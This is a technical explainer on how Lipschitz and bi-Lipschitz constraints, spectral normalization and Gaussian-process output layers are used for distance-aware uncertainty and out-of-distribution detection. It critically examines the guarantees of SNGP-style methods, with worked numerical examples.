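# Lipschitz and bi-Lipschitz constraints for distance-aware uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection

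## Background: stretching, shrinking and collapsing distances in a neural network

A Lipschitz constraint limits how much a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. A bi-Lipschitz constraint also limits how much the function can shrink that distance. Some machine learning researchers impose both limits on neural networks to estimate uncertainty. If unfamiliar inputs stay far from familiar ones inside the network, a simple measure of distance can flag them.

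A network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of object ends in a softmax function, which turns ten raw scores, called logits, into ten probabilities that add up to 1. None of the ten stands for "something else", so if the network is given a brain scan, it still returns ten probabilities, and one of them may well be close to 1. An input like the brain scan, which comes from a different source than the training data, is called out-of-distribution (OOD).

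In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that networks built from ReLU units cannot avoid this overconfidence. A ReLU unit passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant on each. If almost any input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the point αx eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes at a steady rate. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows without limit, and softmax gives that class a probability that tends to 1. The theorem needs an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues also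 proved that a radial basis function network, which computes its scores from the distances between the input and the training points, gives every class nearly the same probability when the input is far from all of those points.

Epistemic uncertainty in a prediction comes from a lack of data or knowledge, so more data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the outcome itself and remains however much data is collected. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, give the example of noise in a sensor. A model should have high epistemic uncertainty on an OOD input, but softmax probabilities do not reliably capture it. According to van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, they reliably capture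 only aleatoric uncertainty, such as whether a scrawled digit is a 3 or an 8.

A common remedy is a deep ensemble, in which several networks are trained separately on the same task and their disagreement measures the uncertainty. Ensembles work well, but five networks need about five times the computing of one. Single-pass methods are designed to give comparable estimates from one run of one network. Most methods built on bi-Lipschitz constraints are single-pass.

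### Feature collapse

We can split a classifier into a feature extractor and an output layer. The feature extractor h is the whole network except the output layer. It turns an input x into a vector of numbers h(x), called the features, which the output layer then turns into logits. If two inputs have the same features, the output layer gives them the same prediction and the same uncertainty, however different the inputs are.

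The standard illustration is the two-moons data, two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, one for each class. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, drew 500 points from each crescent and held out a separate cluster of OOD points from training. All their models separated the crescents almost perfectly, but an ensemble of ten 12-layer networks was uncertain only along the boundary between the two classes. It was confident far from both crescents and at the OOD cluster.

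The output layer is part of the problem. An ordinary one multiplies the features by a set of weights for each class, so its confidence reflects the distance from the decision boundary, which can be large where there is no data. Liu and colleagues replaced it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with the distance from the training points, here in feature space. The result was still too confident near the OOD cluster, because the feature extractor had already moved the cluster close to the training data. *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) shows the same effect by projecting the features of an ordinary network onto two dimensions, where OOD points that were separate in the original plane land on top of the class data.

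Van Amersfoort and colleagues named this effect feature collapse in a 2020 paper. Ordinary training does nothing to discourage it, as a small example from the paper shows. Suppose each input has two coordinates, both drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the label depends only on the sign of the first, apart from a little noise. The best possible classifier ignores the second coordinate. A feature extractor that has dropped that coordinate gives the input (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0), even though (1, 1000) lies a thousand standard deviations away from the training data.

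Whether that is an error depends on what the second coordinate represents. If it is a medical measurement, a doctor would want to know about a value of 1000, but if it is the surface temperature of a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. Collapse can even raise accuracy, since much of learning to classify is discarding irrelevant variation. A constraint that forbids collapse may therefore lower accuracy, and the designer cannot tell from the labels which variation to keep.

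Some training objectives even encourage collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies deep kernel learning, which trains a feature extractor and a Gaussian process together. The training objective contains a penalty equal to the log-determinant of a matrix of similarities between the training points' features, plus a noise term. The penalty falls as the features get closer to each other, so training pushes them together. In a two-dimensional test with two round clusters of data, an unconstrained extractor mapped the whole plane onto a single line, and a marked point from an empty part of the plane ended up among the points of one class.

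### The two bounds

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number M for which ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ M·‖x − x′‖ holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. In other words, it is the largest factor by which f can stretch a distance. A feature extractor h is bi-Lipschitz if there are two positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that, for every pair of inputs,

L₁·d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂·d(x, x′),

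where d is a distance between inputs.

The right-hand inequality prevents a small change in the input from causing a large change in the features. Without it, faint pixel noise could give a familiar photograph features like those of an unfamiliar one. The left-hand inequality prevents feature collapse, in which clearly different inputs have nearly the same features. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) call the first property smoothness and the second sensitivity in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*.

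Smoothness alone does not prevent distances from collapsing. A constant function satisfies the upper bound for any L₂ but sends every input to the same point. In van Amersfoort and colleagues' 2020 experiments on the two-moons data, a training penalty that only punished steep changes left regions of high confidence extending beyond the crescents. A penalty that also punished flatness removed these regions, although the group could not fully explain why, because the penalty acts along only one direction at each input.

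The definition also leaves open which distance d to use. Liu and colleagues want d to reflect meaningful differences, so that the distance between two sentences depends on their meanings rather than on how many words differ. The usual ways of enforcing the bounds instead use the Euclidean distance between the raw numbers that enter the network. With that distance, a bi-Lipschitz extractor preserves differences between pixels whether or not they correspond to differences between objects. Liu and colleagues call a model distance-aware when its uncertainty grows with an input's distance from the training data, and this definition also depends on a suitable d.

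### Spectral normalization

A network is a chain of layers, and multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 2 and the next by at most 3, the two together stretch them by at most 6. ReLU and many other activation functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so in a plain network the bound depends only on the weight matrices.

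A matrix stretches or shrinks space by fixed factors along a set of perpendicular directions. These factors are its singular values, and the largest, σmax(W), is the Lipschitz constant of multiplication by the matrix W. Spectral normalization keeps it below a chosen bound c by rescaling the matrix at every training step:

W ← W·min(1, c/σmax(W)).

If the largest singular value is already below c, the rule leaves W unchanged. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced a stricter version that always divides W by σmax(W). Researchers first used such upper bounds for other purposes. Miyato and colleagues wanted to stabilize the training of image generators, and *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) applied the looser rule above to make classifiers resist adversarial perturbations, which are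 small changes to an input chosen to cause an error.

Computing all the singular values of a large matrix at every training step would be slow, so implementations estimate only the largest, using power iteration. The procedure starts with a random vector u, multiplies it by the transpose of W, and rescales the result to length 1 to get a vector v. It then multiplies v by W and rescales again to get a new u. Each round amplifies the direction that W stretches most, and uᵀWv approaches σmax(W). Because the weights change little between steps, Miyato and colleagues reused u from the previous step and found one round per step sufficient.

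The matrix W = diag(3, 0.5), which triples the first coordinate and halves the second, illustrates power iteration and its main limitation. Starting from a vector with two equal entries, one round gives an estimate of 2.96 and two rounds give 2.99997, against a true value of 3. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so the rescaled matrix can slightly exceed the bound. The method in *Invertible Residual Networks* depends on the bound, so Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2019) checked the exact values after training.

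With c = 0.9 and the exact value of σmax, spectral normalization multiplies W by 0.9/3 = 0.3 and produces diag(0.9, 0.15). This enforces the upper bound but makes collapse worse, because distances along the second coordinate, which W already halved, now shrink to 15% of their original size. After ten such layers, a difference of 1 in the first coordinate shrinks to 0.35, while a difference of 1 in the second shrinks to about six billionths.

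An alternative is to lower only the singular values that exceed c, which gives diag(0.9, 0.5). *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) proves that this is the smallest change to W that satisfies the bound, and that dividing the whole matrix only approximates this minimal change. The second direction still shrinks by half in every layer, because an upper bound doesn't require raising small singular values.

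Skip connections provide the missing lower bound. A layer with a skip connection adds its input back to its output, so it computes x + Wx instead of Wx. In the example, the matrix that acts on x becomes I + W, where I is the identity matrix. Its singular values are 1.9 and 1.15, so neither direction shrinks.

Guaranteeing that a layer does not collapse distances takes both the skip connection and the normalization. For example, if W = diag(−1, 0.5), then I + W = diag(0, 1.5), which erases the first coordinate. Normalization with c = 0.9 first turns W into diag(−0.9, 0.45), so the sum becomes diag(0.1, 1.45), and the first coordinate shrinks to a tenth of its size instead of vanishing. Behrmann and colleagues proved more generally that if the part added to x has a Lipschitz constant L below 1, the layer changes every distance by a factor between 1 − L and 1 + L. Liu and colleagues' method,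 SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), combines layers of this kind with a Gaussian-process output layer.

### Measuring success

An OOD detector scores how unusual each input is and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The usual measure of a detector's quality is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random OOD input as more unusual than a random familiar one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUROC does not depend on the choice of threshold.

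In a 2021 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues, a deep kernel learning model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, classified 93.6% of test images correctly. But its AUROC for telling those photographs from pictures of house numbers was 0.498, no better than chance. A version with skip connections and spectral normalization reached 0.959. The two versions also used different network architectures, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the constraint alone. A second deep kernel model, with the same change of architecture, rose only from 0.876 to 0.958.

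Images of house numbers are an easy out-of-distribution (OOD) test for a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, such as those in CIFAR-10. The benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) separates near-OOD data, which differ from the training data only in what they depict, from far-OOD data, which also differ clearly in style. For CIFAR-10, its near-OOD images come from other collections of small photographs, and its far-OOD images include handwritten digits and textures.

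Near-OOD images remain much harder to detect than far-OOD ones. In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) tested 18 detectors on classifiers trained on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes. With a vision transformer as the classifier, a strong detector based on distances between features had an AUROC of 0.93 on far-OOD images and 0.80 on near-OOD ones. Adding a signal they designed for near-OOD images raised the near-OOD AUROC to only 0.81. They attribute the gap to the features, because far-OOD images mostly fail to activate those typical of the predicted class, while near-OOD images activate them much as familiar images do.

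A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two. For example, if a model is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 90%, those cases contribute a gap of 0.10. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.028 for an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.153 on corrupted versions of the same images. They also point out that a low ECE can mean little, because a predictor that ignores its input and always reports how common each class is will be perfectly calibrated on familiar data. As an OOD detector it would have an AUROC of 0.5, since it gives every input the same score.

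## The theoretical case for distance-aware networks

The theoretical case for distance awareness comes mainly from Liu and colleagues. They argue from decision theory that when a model knows nothing about an input, the safest prediction gives every class the same probability. A model can follow this rule only if it recognises such inputs, and Liu and colleagues propose using distance from the training data to identify them. They then show how to build a network whose features preserve that distance within known bounds.

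### The minimax argument

Consider a chatbot that answers questions about the weather. Its developers trained it on weather questions, each labelled with one of K kinds of request, but its users can type anything. Liu and colleagues divide all possible inputs into an in-domain part, where the training data came from, and an out-of-domain part, which contains everything else. They write the true probability of label y for input x as a mixture of the two:

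p\*(y | x) = p\*(y | x, in)·P(in) + p\*(y | x, out)·P(out).

The training data carry information only about in-domain labels. More in-domain data would not help, because Liu and colleagues do not assume that out-of-domain labels behave similarly.

The analysis compares predictions using a strictly proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. One example is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. Expected calibration error is unsuitable because a predictor that ignores its input can bring it down to zero.

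Nobody can minimise the expected penalty out of domain, because it depends on labels nobody has seen. Liu and colleagues therefore minimise the worst-case penalty. They describe the problem as a game in which the model outputs probabilities and an opponent, called nature, then picks the labels that maximise the penalty. The training data restrict nature's choice only in domain.

For the Brier score, the solution takes only a few lines. If the model predicts the probabilities p₁, …, p_K and the correct class turns out to be k, the penalty is

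Σⱼ pⱼ² − 2p_k + 1.

The penalty is largest when the correct class is the one with the smallest predicted probability. The sum of squared probabilities is at least 1/K and the smallest probability is at most 1/K, and both equal 1/K only when the prediction is uniform. The uniform prediction therefore has the lowest worst-case penalty, 1 − 1/K, which is 0.9 with ten classes. A model that gives one of the ten classes a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly has a penalty of about 0.01 if it is right and about 1.79 if it is wrong.

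Liu and colleagues prove the same result for a wide family of scoring rules, the Bregman scores, which includes the logarithmic score used to train most classifiers. Their complete solution is

p(y | x) = p(y | x, in)·P(in) + (1/K)·P(out).

Suppose the chatbot's network assigns a probability of 0.95 to one of ten kinds of request. If the input has a 50% chance of being in-domain, the formula lowers this to 0.525. If the chance is 2%, the result is 0.117, close to the uniform value of 0.1.

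In a footnote, Liu and colleagues call the uniform prediction conservative, because it assumes that the true class is always as different as possible from the predicted one. They give the example of a cancer model whose patient turns out to have another cancer that needs a completely different treatment. They also mention pickup trucks, which are a class in CIFAR-100 but not in CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 classifier shown a pickup truck would do better to favour "truck" than to spread its probability evenly over all ten classes. Near-OOD inputs, which are the hardest to detect, often resemble a training class in this way, so the uniform prediction suits them least.

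The proof also assumes that P(in) is known. Liu and colleagues use the formula to show that P(in) appears in the only optimal solution, so a model that ignores P(in) cannot be optimal. They do not offer the formula as a practical algorithm.

### From in-domain probability to distance

The next step is less secure. Liu and colleagues infer that a model needs a good notion of distance from the training data in order to estimate P(in). They call a model distance-aware if some summary u(x) of its prediction, such as its entropy or variance, satisfies

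u(x) = v(d(x, X_in)), where d(x, X_in) = E[d(x, x′)].

Here v is a monotonic function, so a greater distance never means less uncertainty. The expectation is over the in-domain inputs x′, so d(x, X_in) is the average distance from x to those inputs. They describe distance awareness as a necessary condition for minimax-optimal uncertainty estimates.

The minimax formula does not imply this condition. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, began with the same kind of mixture but wrote the in-domain probability separately for each input. By Bayes' rule,

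P(in | x) = p(x | in)·P(in) / [p(x | in)·P(in) + p(x | out)·P(out)],

where p(x | in) and p(x | out) measure how densely familiar and unfamiliar inputs occur around x. This is a comparison of two densities, and distance does not appear in it. Suppose that familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0, unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution around 3, both have a standard deviation of 1, and both are equally common. The inputs 2 and −2 are equally far from the familiar data. But the probability of being in-domain is 0.18 at 2 and above 0.9999 at −2, and no function of distance alone can give both values.

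Distance is a good substitute for P(in | x) if we also assume that unfamiliar inputs are spread thinly and evenly over the whole space. P(in | x) then depends only on the density of the familiar data, which usually falls with distance from those data. Without examples of unfamiliar inputs, there is little reason to assume anything more specific. Distance awareness is therefore a sensible default, though it does not follow from the minimax result.

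Mukhoti and colleagues give a reason for using distance that does not involve worst cases, which is that epistemic uncertainty about an input should fall once that input is added to the training set. Uncertainty measures based on distance or density behave this way, because adding a remote point to the training set puts data where there was none. Other definitions of epistemic uncertainty do not mention distance. For example, *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) defines it through the predictor's expected excess error.

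Meinke and Hein derived a guarantee from the ratio of two densities. They modelled the familiar images as one mixture of Gaussians and a large collection of miscellaneous images, representing everything else, as another. If every Gaussian in the second mixture is wider than every Gaussian in the first, the second density dominates far from the data. They proved that beyond a computable distance, no class receives a probability above (1 + ε)/K, for any chosen ε above 0. They also bounded the confidence over a whole ball of inputs around a given point. The guarantee holds for any classifier, including a ReLU network. It needs no bi-Lipschitz feature extractor because the distances are between the inputs themselves, rescaled according to how the training images vary. Bi-Lipschitz features matter only if we want to measure distance in learned features.

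The average in the definition causes a separate problem. If the training data form two tight clusters of equal size on a line, at −10 and 10, every point between them has an average distance of 10 from the data, so the empty midpoint counts as no less familiar than the clusters. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the definition, uses the average squared distance. This is 100 at the midpoint and 200 at either cluster, so the midpoint counts as closer to the training data than the clusters do. Distance to the nearest training point avoids the problem and fits the purpose of the definition better.

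### Why an ordinary classifier is not distance-aware

An ordinary classifier fails the definition under either reading, because its confidence reflects distance from the decision boundary. Suppose a two-class classifier has features h₁ and h₂ and a logit gap of 2h₁, and its training data cluster around (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Its confidence is 0.982 at the centre of either cluster and also at (2, 1000), because moving parallel to the boundary does not change the gap. At (20, 0), which is also far from all the data, its confidence is within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ of 1.

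Hein and colleagues proved that such overconfidence far from the data is a general problem with ReLU networks, including those with convolutional and residual layers and with average or max pooling.

The theorem still applies to a spectrally normalized residual network with ReLU units and an ordinary output layer, because spectral normalization only rescales weight matrices. Such a network may preserve distances very well and still be extremely confident far from the data. Preserving distances places the features of unfamiliar inputs far from those of the training data, and an ordinary output layer assigns high confidence to such remote features. Bi-Lipschitz methods therefore have to change the output layer as well.

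Adjusting the logits afterwards does not solve the problem. Temperature scaling, a common adjustment, divides all the logits by a constant, but with a constant of 10, the network still reaches the same confidence about ten times farther out. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a specially designed class does prevent arbitrarily high confidence, although Hein and colleagues had expected that giving the classifier an option to reject an input would not help. In a ReLU network, the extra class comes to dominate the original ones as the input moves away from the data.

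Liu and colleagues recommend using distance from the decision boundary to find ambiguous inputs when all test inputs come from the same source as the training data. They recommend distance from the training data when the source may change and mistakes have serious consequences, and they suggest that a model can combine the two.

### How a Gaussian process measures distance

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before any data arrive, the function's value at each input has a normal distribution, here with mean 0 and variance 1. A formula called the kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. SNGP uses the radial basis function kernel,

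k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2),

which is close to 1 for neighbouring inputs and close to 0 for distant ones.

Suppose we observe the function's value y at a single training point, without noise. At a distance d from that point, the correlation with the observed value is exp(−d²/2). The standard formulas for normal distributions then give

mean = y·exp(−d²/2) and variance = 1 − exp(−d²).

The variance is 0 at the training point and rises to 0.22 at d = 0.5, 0.63 at d = 1 and 0.98 at d = 2, while the mean approaches 0. In a classifier whose function values are the logits, all the logits therefore approach 0 far from the data, and the softmax probabilities approach a uniform distribution. This is the minimax prediction, and the model produces it without explicitly estimating P(in).

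With more training points, the variance becomes 1 − kᵀK⁻¹k, where the vector k contains the kernel values between the new input and each training point, and the matrix K contains those between the training points. In the example with clusters at −10 and 10, the variance is close to 0 in the clusters and close to 1 at the midpoint, as we want. Liu and colleagues present the Gaussian process as a classic example of distance awareness, but it does not satisfy their definition as written. The definition requires uncertainty to be a function of average distance from the data. The clusters and the midpoint have the same average distance, so they would need to have the same uncertainty.

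The variance also levels off quickly. In 32-bit arithmetic, it rounds to 1 once d is a little above 4, so inputs at distances of 5 and 50 get the same score. The unit of distance is adjustable, but the designer always has to choose a range over which the variance is informative.

Hein and colleagues' result for radial basis function networks shows how far "far away" has to be. Suppose the scores come from kernels of the form exp(−γd²), K is the number of classes, and A is the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. If r is the distance to the nearest training point and

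r² ≥ (1/γ)·log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

then every class has a probability within ε of 1/K. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 10, every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 once r exceeds 2.2.

The choice of uncertainty measure also matters. In 2020, Liu and colleagues plotted the variance of the logits and an uncertainty score computed from the predicted probabilities on two-dimensional data. The probability-based score followed the decision boundary more closely, and they suggested that the variance might be better for detecting OOD inputs.

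A Gaussian process applied directly to images relies on distances between pixel values, and it tends to generalise poorly on data with so many dimensions. The usual solution is to let a neural network extract features first and apply the Gaussian process to those. The time needed to invert K also grows with the cube of the number of training points, so SNGP approximates the exact calculation.

The Gaussian process then measures distances between features, which need not reflect distances between inputs. The same gap limits the guarantee for *Density-Softmax* (Bui and Liu, 2023), which multiplies the logits by an estimate of how common the features are in the training data, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Bui and Liu prove that the method's predictions become uniform as the features move infinitely far from the training features, and they also claim that it is minimax optimal. But their theory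 places only an upper Lipschitz bound on the feature extractor, which does not rule out feature collapse. OOD inputs could therefore have the same features as the training data, and the proof of distance awareness would still hold in feature space.

### Residual blocks with known bounds

To connect distances between features with distances between inputs, Liu and colleagues use residual blocks, the layers with skip connections described earlier. A block computes h(x) = x + g(x), where g is α-Lipschitz with α below 1. To prove the bounds for one block, take two inputs x and x′ and write

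Δ = x − x′ and Γ = g(x) − g(x′).

The outputs then differ by Δ + Γ, and the length of Γ is at most α‖Δ‖. By the triangle inequality, adding Γ to Δ changes the length of Δ by at most the length of Γ, so

(1 − α)‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖Δ + Γ‖ ≤ (1 + α)‖Δ‖.

The next block starts from these outputs and changes their distance by a factor between the same two limits. After n blocks, the network is bi-Lipschitz with

L₁ = (1 − α)ⁿ and L₂ = (1 + α)ⁿ.

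For ten blocks, the bounds are as follows:

| α | L₁ | L₂ | L₂/L₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.59 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 57.7 | 59,049 |
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 | 6 × 10¹² |

The lower bound is positive in every row, so two different inputs always have different features. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) gives this property, injectivity, as a reason why bi-Lipschitz functions help to separate OOD inputs from familiar ones. But injectivity alone is a weak safeguard. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so two images can be at most about 55 apart. With α = 0.9, the theorem guarantees that the features of two images that far apart differ by at least 5.5 billionths, which a Gaussian process cannot distinguish from zero in practice. With α = 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 19.

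A small α makes it hard for the network to separate classes that lie close together in the input space. Ten blocks with α = 0.01, for example, cannot change any distance by much more than 10%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a very strict bound harms accuracy by pushing each block towards the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. They consider strict preservation of distance probably undesirable and aim to preserve it approximately. The theorem also requires the features to have as many dimensions as the input, which is rarely true of image classifiers.

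### What the bounds guarantee about order

The definition of distance awareness is about order: an input that is farther from the training data should never have lower uncertainty. Suppose that the input a is at a distance d(a) from its nearest training point, and b is at a distance d(b) from its own. The features of a are at least L₁·d(a) away from those of every training point. The features of b are at most L₂·d(b) away from those of its nearest training point. We can therefore be certain that a stays farther away than b only if L₁·d(a) is greater than L₂·d(b), or

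d(a) > (L₂/L₁)·d(b).

For ten blocks with α = 0.1, the order of a and b can reverse unless a is more than 7.4 times as far from the data as b. With α = 0.9, a has to be about six trillion times as far.

A network can satisfy the theorem's Lipschitz condition and still reverse which of two inputs is closer to the training data. Suppose it has ten residual blocks, each mapping (x, y) to (x − 0.1x, y + 0.1y). The added part, (−0.1x, 0.1y), is 0.1-Lipschitz, as the theorem requires. Together, the ten blocks multiply x by 0.35 and y by 2.59. If the only training point is at the origin, the input (2.1, 0) is seven times as far from it as (0, 0.3), but its features are closer, at a distance of 0.73 rather than 0.78. A Gaussian process on these features has a lower variance at the farther input (0.41) than at the nearer one (0.45).

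The theorem thus does not guarantee the monotonic relation that the definition requires, even with an ideal Gaussian process and a perfect choice of input distance. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) repeats the common explanation that spectral normalization keeps inputs far from the training data far away in feature space. This is correct only for inputs that are far enough away, and L₁ determines how far that is.

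With one training point, the variance at a distance d from it is at least 1 − exp(−L₁²d²). A Gaussian process on the raw input reaches a variance of 0.63 at d = 1. A ten-block network with α = 0.1 is guaranteed to reach that variance only at d = 2.9, and one with α = 0.9 only at a distance of ten billion. Liu and colleagues prove that as the distance goes to infinity, SNGP's predictions become uniform, either exactly or approximately depending on how they are computed. That result holds for any positive L₁, but images can't be infinitely far apart because their pixel values are limited. However, the bounds describe the worst case, and a trained network may preserve order much better than they guarantee.

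One way to strengthen the guarantee is to control L₁ and L₂ for the whole network, as *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* does, instead of multiplying the bounds of separate blocks. The designer can then choose the ratio L₂/L₁ directly. A ratio of 1 would preserve the order of distances, but the network could then only rotate, reflect, shift and uniformly rescale its input. Since the kernel depends only on distances, a Gaussian process on those features would be equivalent to one on the raw input with a different length scale.

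## Why real networks do not inherit the guarantee

The residual-block theorem assumes that the features have as many dimensions as the input, and image classifiers almost never meet this condition. For example, the Wide ResNet that van Amersfoort and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 maps each image's 3,072 input values to 640 features. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, proved that no network with fewer features than input dimensions is bi-Lipschitz, whatever its weights.

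### The dimension argument

If the feature extractor were a single matrix with 640 rows and 3,072 columns, it would map at least 2,432 independent directions to zero. We could add any multiple of such a direction to an image without changing its features. A nonlinear extractor with the same input and output dimensions must also map some different images to the same features.

A continuous map h from n dimensions to m, with m smaller than n, cannot have a positive lower bound L₁. If it did, two different inputs would always have different features. Appending n − m zeros to every feature vector would then turn h into a continuous map from n-dimensional space into itself that never merges two inputs. Brouwer proved in 1911 that the image of such a map contains a small ball around each of its points. But the last n − m coordinates of every padded feature vector are zero, so the image contains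 no n-dimensional ball. The same proof works inside any open region, however small, so training cannot confine the failure to one part of the input space.

The proof does not show how far apart the merged inputs are. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem, another result from topology, addresses this by implying that any continuous map from the surface of an n-dimensional cube to fewer than n dimensions gives some pair of opposite points the same value. The possible CIFAR-10 images form a cube, and opposite points on its surface are photographic negatives of each other. Every continuous extractor with fewer features than pixel values therefore gives some image the same features as its negative.

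Liu and colleagues accept that strict preservation of distance is impossible when the features have fewer dimensions than the input. They define distance relative to the data manifold, the thin curved surface on which natural inputs lie, and a map into fewer dimensions can preserve distances on such a surface. But OOD inputs may lie off the surface. Suppose all the training points lie on the horizontal axis of a plane and the extractor keeps only the horizontal coordinate. The extractor preserves every distance between training points, but it gives (3, 1000) the same features as (3, 0).

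We could widen the manifold to all natural images, including house numbers and brain scans. The theorem does not rule out a lower bound on that larger set, but training does not enforce one there. The residual-block theorem was appealing because its bound held everywhere, without requiring any examples of unfamiliar inputs.

### Further gaps in practice

Even where the dimensions match, common implementations break other conditions of the theorem. A residual block's lower bound is 1 − α, where α is the Lipschitz constant of the residual branch, so the bound disappears once α reaches 1. According to Smith and colleagues, most work on single-pass uncertainty nevertheless sets the spectral normalization coefficient between 3 and 6, because looser bounds perform better. Liu and colleagues tune the coefficient on validation data. In DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), the constrained form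 of deep kernel learning, van Amersfoort and colleagues set it to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

Batch normalization also stretches distances. It subtracts each channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest |γ|/σ over all channels, so a channel with γ = 1 and σ = 0.1 stretches differences tenfold. In 15 ordinary Wide ResNets, van Amersfoort and colleagues found constants of up to about 12, and |γ|/σ was above 1 in 95% of the channels. SNGP applies spectral normalization only to the convolutions. If a branch's convolutions have a combined constant of 0.5, one batch normalization layer with a constant of 12 could raise the branch's constant to 6.

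DUE corrects this by applying spectral normalization to batch normalization too, dividing γ by the layer's Lipschitz constant, scaled by the chosen bound. The whole network then has a finite upper bound, but with a coefficient of 3 it still has no positive lower bound. Smith and colleagues found networks difficult to train when they forced batch normalization's Lipschitz constant below 1. They moved batch normalization from the residual branches to between the blocks, where it rescales each channel and cannot map two different inputs to the same output unless some scale is zero.

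Convolutions cause a subtler problem. A convolution is multiplication by a very large matrix that repeats the same few weights. Miyato and colleagues instead estimated the norm of a small matrix that lists each weight once, and the two norms can differ. For example, the small matrix for a 3-by-3 kernel of ones has norm 3, but the convolution multiplies a uniform grey image by 9. Dividing the kernel by 3 gives the small matrix a norm of 1, but the convolution still stretches some differences between images threefold.

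Behrmann and colleagues avoid this by running power iteration with the convolution itself and its transpose. The estimate can still be slightly below the true norm. DUE uses the same method for kernels larger than 1 by 1.

Skip connections can also differ from those the theorem assumes. Where a network reduces resolution, the skip path commonly includes a strided convolution, so the block no longer adds its unchanged input to the output.

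### Which image content survives downsampling

Smith and colleagues proposed that a spectrally normalized network preserves differences in the coarse structure of images, even though it loses fine detail. This would explain why these methods can work well without the guarantee.

We can write any image as a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies describe fine texture. Strided convolution, average pooling and max pooling are each equivalent to an operation at full resolution followed by decimation, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest. With a stride of two, it keeps every second pixel in each direction. Decimation has no learned weights, so training cannot change this step.

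A row of pixels with the values 1, 0, 1, 0 becomes 1, 1 after decimation, and so does the row 1, 1, 1, 1. This effect, in which a high-frequency pattern turns into a copy of a low-frequency one, is called aliasing. A CIFAR-10-sized image of such stripes lies 39 units from a plain white image, and the maximum distance between any two images is about 55. The two become identical if decimation acts on them directly, so aliasing is a form of feature collapse.

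By the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, decimation by a factor of 2 preserves all frequencies below half of the original maximum. Two such layers shrink a 32-by-32 image to 8 by 8 and preserve frequencies below a quarter of the original maximum. Blurring the image before decimation prevents aliasing by removing the high frequencies, so the stripes become grey instead of white. This loses just as much information, but makes it easier to predict which information is lost.

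The remaining question is whether the residual blocks preserve low-frequency differences until decimation. Let H(x) be the low-frequency part of x, and let f(x) = x + g(x) be a residual block. Smith and colleagues argue as follows:

1. A convolution multiplies each frequency by its own factor, so it cannot move content from one frequency to another. Spectral normalization keeps these factors below 1.
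2. A ReLU multiplies the image by a mask of zeros and ones, which spreads content across frequencies.
3. If low frequencies dominate the difference between two images, meaning that they hold more of it than any other band of equal width, this spreading can only reduce the low-frequency difference.
4. The branch g therefore shrinks low-frequency distances by some factor L below 1, and the triangle inequality gives

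‖H(f(x)) − H(f(x′))‖ ≥ (1 − L)·‖H(x) − H(x′)‖.

Decimation preserves H(f(x)), so the bound still holds after downsampling. The bound covers a whole network only if low frequencies dominate the difference at every layer, which Smith and colleagues do not prove.

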